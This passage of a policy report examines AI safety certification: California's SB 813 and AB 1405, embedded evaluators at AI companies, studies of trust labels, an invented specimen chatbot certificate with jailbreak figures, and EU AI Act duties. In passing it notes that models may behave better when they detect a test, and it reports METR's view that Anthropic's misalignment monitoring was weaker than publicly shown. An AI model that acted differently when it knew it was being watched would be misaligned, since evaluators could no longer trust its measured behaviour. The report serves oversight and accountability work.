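| Penalty for the assessor | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal and referral to the Attorney General |

#### SB 813

The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (2026), puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of designation. The agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The 2028 deadline applies to these rules, so the first designations may come later.

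An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. The applicant may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Even under this rule, the assessor in the earlier example could still lose $200,000 a year. The agency must also have procedures for acting on conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

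Each designated organisation reports to the agency and the legislature once a year on its methods, its governance and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or security, but must normally explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. The reports would help readers judge an assessor but not choose a chatbot, because the law does not require the reports to include any model's results.

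SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage one of these organisations before developing, deploying or operating a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. California must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits of large developers.

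If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the audit as evidence of care, and the person harmed could answer that the assessor left out the attack that caused the damage. This is a sensible compromise, because developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient assessor if passing an audit ended the case.

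#### AB 1405

The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a stricter register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct through the register. After an audit, the auditor gives the client a signed and dated statement that the work followed the law. The summary mentions no duty to publish the audit report.

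Auditors may not discuss or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. They must also turn down work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The law protects employees who report wrongdoing. Accountants who hold a state licence can skip some of the requirements.

The register may not cover the certificates described here. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. If the term means the same in AB 1405, an assessor who measured a classifier's drop in accuracy for a voluntary certificate might not need to register.

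#### What the legislature removed

As it stood in June 2026, SB 813 was more ambitious. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission with representatives of developers, workers, academics and civil society. The commission would have written a minimum tier of standards for meeting state law and an advanced tier for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety, efficacy, reliability and security. The bill also allowed voluntary pilot programmes to find out whether the standards worked.

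None of this is in the enacted law. Instead, the agency considers existing standards and convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The June bill listed robustness among the qualities a designated organisation had to be able to assess, but the final criteria refer only to assessing "the risks" of a model and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. California therefore lost the most obvious place for a public pass mark on resistance to attack.

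AB 1405 also became weaker. An earlier version would have opened the register in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final version, an auditor could apply for a job at the developer the day after finishing the audit. The general rule on conflicts might cover an auditor who had planned this all along, but such a plan would be much harder to prove than a date on an employment contract.

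#### Whether the profession is ready

Industry groups objected that AI auditing hardly exists as a profession. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the legislature that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources. The Alliance preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, and wanted standards to come from international bodies such as ISO. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations also complained about the missing standards and resources.

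Supporters replied that these gaps were the reason for the bills. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that somebody has to decide who is qualified to test models and what the tests should measure. In its analysis, the committee similarly treated industry's letter as evidence that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework rather than a lack of interest. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, adds that other assurance professions developed through decades of experience.

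The supporters have the better argument on professional conduct, because rules about conflicts of interest and record-keeping can be set before there is an agreed test. Industry's objection is stronger on technical standards, and the amendments strengthened it. The Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the commission, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity. With the commission gone, applicants propose their own benchmarks, so two designated organisations could test the same model with different attacks and budgets and publish figures that cannot be compared.

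### What evaluators get in practice

Most outside testing of leading models still happens by agreement with the developer. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a period of time instead of receiving a finished model. The table compares the letter's conditions with two later arrangements, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

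| | The open letter | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Several organisations | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like that of highly privileged employees | Like that of employees | Within an agreed scope |
| Company's influence on publication | Time-limited redactions, for listed reasons only | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

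The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners whom a regulator stations inside a bank. Their access may be similar, but a bank cannot legally dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

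OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. The right to request delays could matter a great deal for certificates, because a warning about a chatbot is of little use after its replacement has come out.

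Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a dangerous model may already have been running inside the company for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which evaluators can't examine by querying the model. Evaluation awareness is also a problem because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

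The first of these reasons matters less for a certificate, which should cover the final version because that is what customers use. The other two apply fully. An assessor has to see the company's monitoring to describe it, and a chatbot that recognised the test would give a larger share of safe answers than it gives customers. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors and benefits from demand for embedded work, but it warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on the company's decisions.

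#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

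METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion as METR about the overall risk but been too optimistic about the defences.

A certificate that keeps the details of a defence confidential has the same weakness. The assessor should therefore state whether the withheld material makes the product look better or worse than the public entry does. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes, includes a similar measure, under which evaluators would publish their view of whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered.

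The review is also some evidence against the fear that assessors always stay silent in return for access. METR criticised a company that had, in effect, just let METR's staff work inside it, and the company could not stop the criticism. One critical report does not show what METR would do if its access were at stake, but the holders of most trust seals never had to face even one such report.

### The Center for Democracy and Technology's conditions

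The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its conditions cover the assessment's scope, the assessor's independence, disclosure, and what happens after a bad result.

An assessment needs to cover the harms that the product could plausibly cause. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT is also concerned that industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A certificate for a consumer product could fail in the same way if it covered weapons in detail but left out bias. FIDO's certificate can leave out bias because developers may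 skip its optional bias test.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a CDT report, recommends matching the assessor's independence to the purpose of the assessment. A developer's own staff can look for bugs, but a claim the public is supposed to rely on needs an outside assessor. Assessors should also disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they tested. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still very hard to build, which makes disclosure more important.

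CDT also warns of capture, where assessors come to serve the companies they assess, and of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Repeated tests by several independent assessors would make capture less likely but could create such a moat, because they would cost a small developer proportionally far more than a large one. Having developers pay into a common fund according to their revenue would reduce this problem.

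Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab and also signed the evaluators' letter, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. An assessor can suspend a certificate, but under California's new laws the developer could keep selling the model without one.

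## What the public understands from a certificate

A voluntary certificate influences developers mainly through their customers, so its effect depends on how customers interpret it. Most experiments on AI labels have found that a label raises trust, but far fewer have examined whether the product deserved that trust.

### How much a label changes trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. They used an existing Swiss label whose auditors check 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Each survey respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label,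 and then rated them again as if the AI had earned it.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The label raised trust more where the stakes were high, though low-stakes ratings also had less room to rise. Even so, people trusted a labelled AI with a diagnosis, a job or a loan less than they trusted an unlabelled one with a playlist or a route.

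These increases may be larger than the label's real effect. Participants gave both ratings in one 15-minute survey, and between the two ratings they were asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision. They could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and no control group rated the same AI twice without a label.

A later study, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. The first of its three experiments had 128 participants, recruited through social media and mostly living in Germany. The label again raised both trust and the intention to use the AI, mainly by making people think the AI was more competent and reliable. In the second experiment, a label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than a plain one. This is slightly worrying,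 because the principles were general and the longer label gave no better test results.

In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. This puts pressure on developers to get certified, which a voluntary scheme needs, but it also hurts small companies that have a good product and cannot afford the test.

The pressure to get a certificate may be weakest for the worst products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose from red to green. Unlabelled products were rated about the same as yellow ones, even though people saw them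 alongside all three colours, so a product that would get a red light may make a better impression without a label.

A developer expecting a red light would therefore do better to stay out of the scheme and be taken for average, while one expecting a green light would do better to join. Pfeuffer's participants gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt, even though customers would have reason to suspect those products if only good ones were submitted.

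Studies disagree on whether labels increase trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment, involving one of its authors, that found no evidence that AI trust labels increased trust. It also reports that research on labels in online shopping first found no effect on trust and years later a strong one. Even where a label raises trust, that trust may be misplaced, as the TRUSTe website seals show.

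### What people think the words mean

Scharowski and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees whether each heading on the label covered what they had expected. Eleven said yes for security, nine for data protection, eight for reliability, and only two for "fair user interaction". One interviewee, a retired teacher, objected that fairness is too subjective to measure like something in natural science. People will raise the same objection to bias entries in a certificate unless the entries name a group and an outcome.

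Even a heading that people find clear can mislead. On the Swiss label, the example given for "reliability" is that the provider keeps the service running. An AI that is always available but often wrong could meet that standard. Some interviewees noticed that accuracy was missing, and one wanted to know whether the AI was right 99 percent of the time or 80. Others warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

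In the survey, 81 percent preferred to use an AI with the label, but only 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. At least a quarter of the participants therefore preferred an AI with the label without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns.

The interviewees also wanted assessors to have no financial ties to the companies they assess, and one complained that organic food already has about 20 competing labels. The 16 practitioners interviewed by Fischer and colleagues, mostly software developers, engineers and other technical staff, were less united about who should issue a label, with some favouring self-certification and others outside certification. By contrast, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay people, reports that both groups preferred independent certifiers. The experts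 wanted new checks after updates, while the lay people wanted annual ones.

A study in which people had to use what they had read gives better evidence of understanding. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed a long report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a card with plain wording, ways to report problems and a space for certifications. They gave either the card or the full report to 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public, and asked them to write an email for or against using the system. All three groups finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. This suggests that a short front page could help readers, although a good email does not prove that its writer judged the risk correctly.

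Their review of earlier research has two more lessons for certificates. People who are not confident with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". When another team tested long and short descriptions of AI models, non-experts found the short ones easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them, perhaps because longer descriptions can seem more thorough.

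### What each format hides

An assessor can publish the same results in four ways.

| Format | What it is good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A quick yes or no | How narrowly the product passed, and whether an uncertified product failed or never took the test |
| Grade | Ranking products at a glance | Differences within a grade, and how the assessor combined unlike results |
| Table of numbers | Judging one risk in detail | Which of the numbers matters to this reader |
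| Machine-readable file | Comparing many products with software | Everything, from a reader without the software |

Two products can pass the same certification with very different results. FIDO certified both Aware's and iProov's face verification products, although Aware's rejected more than 25 times as many genuine attempts. The difference may not matter to people who open one bank account a year, but it would matter to a bank with a million customers.

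Grades give more information than a pass mark, and Pfeuffer prefers them because a red label at least shows that somebody assessed the product. They can still be generous, like the grade of Good in the AILuminate draft. A single overall grade can also offset one risk against another. A chatbot that reliably refused to help with weapons but often mishandled conversations about self-harm might get a B, which would describe neither behaviour well. Pfeuffer found that an overall label changed people's trust, as an earlier label for data security and privacy alone had done, but this doesn't make an overall label a good guide to any particular risk.

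Energy-style labels also draw attention to whatever they display. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees thought more about sustainability after seeing labels that included energy use. An assessor who puts jailbreaks on the front page and bias on the back therefore influences what buyers care about.

#### Files that software can compare

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose an AI risk manifest, a structured file that accompanies a model. They base it on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became widespread because the American government began to require suppliers to provide it. A manifest would identify the model and its intended use, and give its data sources, performance, bias, energy use, security and known limitations in standard fields. A shop, an employer or a phone's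 app store could read thousands of these files and reject any product that lacked a required test.

The proposal's short example covers an invented system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It includes a fairness score of 0.92 and a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. It omits the groups compared and the number of patients, so a program could rank the 0.92 above another product's 0.89 without anyone knowing whether the difference was meaningful. The example also omits results under attack, although the full proposal has fields for threat models and known weaknesses.

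Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that a digital signature proves only that nobody has changed the figures since they were signed, not that the test was fair. They want independent auditors to rerun the evaluation on the same fingerprinted data. This would catch invented results, but not data chosen to make the model look good.

They also expect developers to tune their models to whatever the manifest measures. They propose making developers explain their choice of measure, letting outsiders run random checks on the live model, and revoking a certificate when the model's behaviour in use departs from the certified figures. Having to explain the choice of measure would not deter many developers on its own, but the random checks might.

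A certificate can use more than one format. The assessor can produce a short front page, a detailed second page and a file from one set of results. If all three come from the same data, a marketing department cannot raise 91 percent to "over 95" on the front page without being noticed.

### Whether certificates make people trust too much

Most of these studies measured people's trust in the AI but not whether the AI deserved it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of research on trust in AI, which often relies on overall ratings that are not tied to how well the system performs. In her experiment, Pfeuffer assigned the colours to the products at random and set no thresholds between red, yellow and green. People knew which general principles the label was supposed to reflect, but their trust followed the colour, which was not based on any measurement.

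An experiment with 644 people tested the worry more directly. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises it, but the figures need some caution because this is again a consultancy's account of other people's research. Participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations, and the systems varied in whether they had a certificate and whether they were reliable. Before anyone had used the system, the certificate made people slightly more trusting (average trust was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without) and slightly lowered their vigilance, meaning how closely they intended to watch for mistakes (3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without).

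Using a system can correct a false impression given by its certificate, but only about mistakes that users can see. In the same experiment, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance after people had used the system, and reliability mattered most. Users even lost some trust in unreliable systems with a certificate because they had expected more of them. But someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals will never find out how easily a stranger could get weapon instructions from it.

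People don't judge accurately without a certificate either. Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabelled products as average, which would be too generous to some and too harsh on others. A certificate has to improve on this guess to be worth having, but it doesn't have to make people's judgements perfect.

The experiment with 644 people also offers some evidence that certificates can improve decisions. When the AI was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. This is a benefit, but it does not by itself show better judgement, because people who follow an AI's advice more often in general will also follow more of its correct advice. They would also have to reject its wrong advice at least as often as they would without a certificate.

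The worry is justified for a label that shows only a tick or a colour, because people respond to it whatever the results were. Printing the main results and gaps on the front page is a sensible remedy, and should at least give readers a reason to trust a weak product less than a strong one.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below, the chatbot, the companies and all the results are invented. The headline figures come from the earlier example of a chatbot tested with and without ten known jailbreaks.

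#### Front page (INVENTED SPECIMEN)

| ExampleChat 4.1, as used in the ExampleChat app | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, asked plainly | Safe answers to about 96 in 100 |
| The same requests, with known tricks | Safe answers to about 91 in 100 |
| Skilled people who kept trying | Got harmful help in about 22 of 100 conversations |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Refuses about 6 in 100 |
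| Requests for abuse about a group, with tricks | Writes it in 29 of 100 attempts about disabled people (worst protected) and 12 of 100 about Black people (best protected) |
| Not tested | Whether its answers are correct; languages other than English; pictures and voice; use with your email or other accounts |
| Tested by | Example Assurance, which the developer did not choose |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, unless the public register shows otherwise |

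*These are test results. They do not mean that this chatbot is safe for every use.*

#### Second page (INVENTED SPECIMEN)

Margins are for 95 percent confidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | ExampleChat 4.1, reasoning on. The register holds fingerprints of the weights, system prompt and filter. Intended use: general assistant for adults |
| Attacks | Ten known jailbreaks, each used once on 1,000 fresh requests. Also 300 conversations by 40 paid testers, who knew the type of filter but not its wording. No attacker had a copy of the model |
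| Results | Safe answers: 96.0% plain (±1.2 points), 91.0% with jailbreaks (±1.0), 76.0% with the strongest jailbreak (±2.6). Resilience gap: 5.0 points. Testers succeeded in 22% of conversations (±6) |
| Reusable jailbreaks | None of 1,000 random combinations worked on 75% of weapons requests, so fewer than about 3 in 1,000 probably would |
| Automated judge | People checked 600 answers. Without jailbreaks, the judge missed 1 of 11 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 289 safe ones. With jailbreaks, it missed 3 of 28 and wrongly flagged 2 of 272 |
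| Defences | Filter on requests and answers, switched on. It raises refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects from 3.0% to 6.2%. Rate limit lifted for the test. Misuse monitoring described by the developer but not tested. No robustness guarantee |
| Bias | Eight groups, 500 jailbreaks each. Abuse refused: 88% for Black people (±2.8), 71% for disabled people (±4.0), other groups in between. Harmless requests refused: 4% (±1.7) and 9% (±2.5) |
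| Assessor | Example Assurance, assigned and paid by a common fund. Withheld details make the filter look slightly weaker than this page does |
| Dates | Version fixed 2 November 2026, requests drawn 3 November, tests finished 20 November. First attempt at certification |
| Limits | The gaps on the front page, plus users under 18, combinations of groups, and any attack published after 20 November 2026 |

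The 10,000 jailbreak attempts all use the same 1,000 requests, and some requests are easier to exploit than others. The assessor therefore has to calculate the margin of error for the 91 percent figure from how much the results vary between requests. Treating the attempts as 10,000 independent cases would give a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, which is too small.

The judge's mistakes nearly cancel out here. People found 28 unsafe answers among the 300 with jailbreaks, and the judge flagged 27. The mistakes will not always cancel out, so the second page gives both kinds: unsafe answers the judge missed and safe answers it flagged.

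The file for software would contain every result, including the six groups that the second page leaves out. Part of it might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "INVENTED SPECIMEN",
  "model_version": "ExampleChat 4.1",
  "test_id": "example-jailbreaks-1.0",
  "language": "en",
  "requests": 1000,
  "attempts": 10000,
  "safe_share_plain": 0.960,
  "safe_share_jailbreak": 0.910,
  "margin_jailbreak": 0.010,
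  "expires": "2027-05-31"
}
```

The `test_id` field matters most for comparisons, because a program should rank two chatbots only if their files list the same test and language.

The front page has no grade, colour or tick, since readers might look at nothing else. It gives frequencies instead of percentages and puts the untested risks next to the results. The first untested risk listed is "Whether its answers are correct", because accuracy is what the Swiss interviewees missed and many people would probably assume that a certified chatbot gets its facts right.

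All this is guesswork until the page is tested on the public. A scheme could show one group this specimen and another group the same page with much worse results, such as safe answers to only 60 in 100 requests that use known tricks. If both groups trusted the chatbot equally, the page would have failed, however much people liked it. Trust ratings vary widely from person to person. If they varied as much as the high-stakes ratings in the Swiss survey, 800 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the groups. The scheme should also ask everyone whether the certificate covers medical advice, and rewrite the page if many answer yes.

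## What existing law requires to be tested and published

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to publish a page like the ExampleChat specimen. The EU's AI Act has corresponding requirements for most of the specimen's entries, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk and start in December 2027 at the earliest. Three American states regulate the companies behind the leading chatbots, mainly by requiring them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

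### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, under which a system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. Annex I lists these laws, which cover medical devices, toys and lifts among other things.
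- It has a use listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, or pricing life and health insurance. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people.

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A loan applicant is neither, so has no right to the instructions that the company must give the bank.

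The amendment postponed the duties for both groups.

| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, give delays in writing technical standards and in setting up assessment arrangements in the member states as the reason.

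A system already on the market at the new start date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A credit-scoring model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the requirements. It is debatable whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

#### What the provider must test

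Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It also names the attacks that defences must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- attacks on flaws in the model

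Article 9 adds that the provider must test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Fixing the threshold first stops a provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the results. But the provider sets the threshold, and neither article specifies an attack, a budget or a minimum accuracy. A provider that tested the Pang image classifier with only the weakest PGD attack would have found a drop of 4 points and could say it had tested for adversarial examples. A regulator would have to argue that this test was not appropriate.

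#### What the instructions must state

Article 13 requires deployers to be given instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Article 15 requires the accuracy measures to appear in the instructions too. Neither article expressly requires a figure for accuracy under attack, so a provider might try to comply with a sentence like the one in IBM's fictional example of a FactSheet, which reported that the service "passed these tests".

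The instructions must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". The rules for the technical documentation are stricter, and require it to include the system's accuracy for the groups the provider intends it to be used on, measures of potentially discriminatory impact, and dated, signed test reports. The provider shows this documentation to the authorities and to any outside assessor.

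The amendment makes bias easier to measure. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended this exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use it only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This partly solves the problem that some deployers do not know which groups their users belong to, though users still have to supply the information.

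### When an outside body must check

Under Article 43, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The outside assessors are called notified bodies, and national authorities designate them.

| Type of system | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition from biometric data | The provider, if it fully applies the official standards, otherwise a notified body |
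| All other Annex III uses, including credit, hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements included |

To assess itself, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, and nobody else has to repeat a test. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its number follows the CE marking, so a credit-scoring product will normally have the marking without a number.

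Biometric providers can assess themselves only if the standards exist. The standards are delayed, so more providers would need outside assessment by notified bodies until they are finished.

Face verification is not on the high-risk list, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. This part of the Act therefore does not require a certificate for face verification, even though it is the product type with the most complete existing one, FIDO's.

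#### What a notified body does

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have failed. This rule would restrict assessors who wanted to run white-box attacks routinely.

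The provider can choose any notified body, so it has the usual incentive to look for a lenient one. The Act reduces this incentive by making the provider declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, though they do not have to tell the public.

#### How long a certificate lasts

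Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I products. The notified body can extend it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

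These limits are longer than FIDO's three years and far too long for figures on jailbreaks. They make more sense for what the certificate must state, which is the identity of the system and the provider, the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. A conclusion that a company met the legal requirements may go out of date more slowly than a measured drop in accuracy, although it also depends on the attacks known at the time.

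### What the public will see

Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them. Annex VIII lists what they must enter, including the intended purpose, the declaration of conformity, any notified body's certificate, and the instructions for use. Most of the database will be public. A borrower who knew the name of a credit-scoring product could therefore look up its stated accuracy, but a private bank does not have to register which product it uses.

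The table compares the duties for the credit-scoring model with the fields of a model certificate.

| Certificate field | Nearest duty under the Act | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name in the declaration, version in the technical documentation | Public for the name, authorities for the version |
| Attacks | Test logs and signed test reports | Authorities |
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy figure and level of robustness, but no express duty to give accuracy under attack | Deployers and public |
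| Defences | Description of cybersecurity measures | Authorities |
| Bias | Performance by group "when appropriate" in the instructions, accuracy by group in the technical documentation | Deployers and public for the first, authorities for the second |
| Assessor | None, because the provider assesses itself | Nobody |
| Date | Date of the declaration, with no expiry date | Public |
| Limits | Known circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness | Deployers and public |

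The public will see less of other systems. The Act does not require providers to enter Annex I products in this database unless the products also have an Annex III use. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic device gets the instructions, but the patient does not. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database.

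### Why most consumer chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider states in the instructions, marketing and documentation. The list in Annex III does not include general conversation, companionship, cooking advice or help with homework. A chatbot sold for screening job applicants would be high-risk, while the same model sold as a general assistant normally would not, even though some employers will paste CVs into it.

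For chatbots, Article 50 mainly requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. These duties help people recognise AI but don't require providers to disclose how well it resists attack.

The amendment added one rule that does depend on resistance to misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently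 reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable ways of getting round them. The rule comes close to requiring a jailbreak test for consumer image generators, but it doesn't set a limit on how often the safeguards may fail or require the provider to publish test results.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the large chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. For models already on the market at that time, they have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must document their testing process and evaluation results, and supply this to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the content used in training.

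The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security threats.

The AI Office may therefore be able to obtain results for the leading chatbots that resemble those in the specimen certificate, but the Act treats this information as confidential. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, from which users can learn only that a chatbot's model is powerful. The tests also concern risks to the EU as a whole, so they could leave out how reliably a chatbot handles a conversation about self-harm or whether it protects some groups less well than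 others.

### How standards turn these duties into tests

"Appropriate" robustness becomes testable when somebody defines it. The Act leaves most of this to harmonised standards, in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a legal duty.
2. Their committees agree on what to measure, how to test it and what to record.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
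4. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the duty, as far as the standard covers it.

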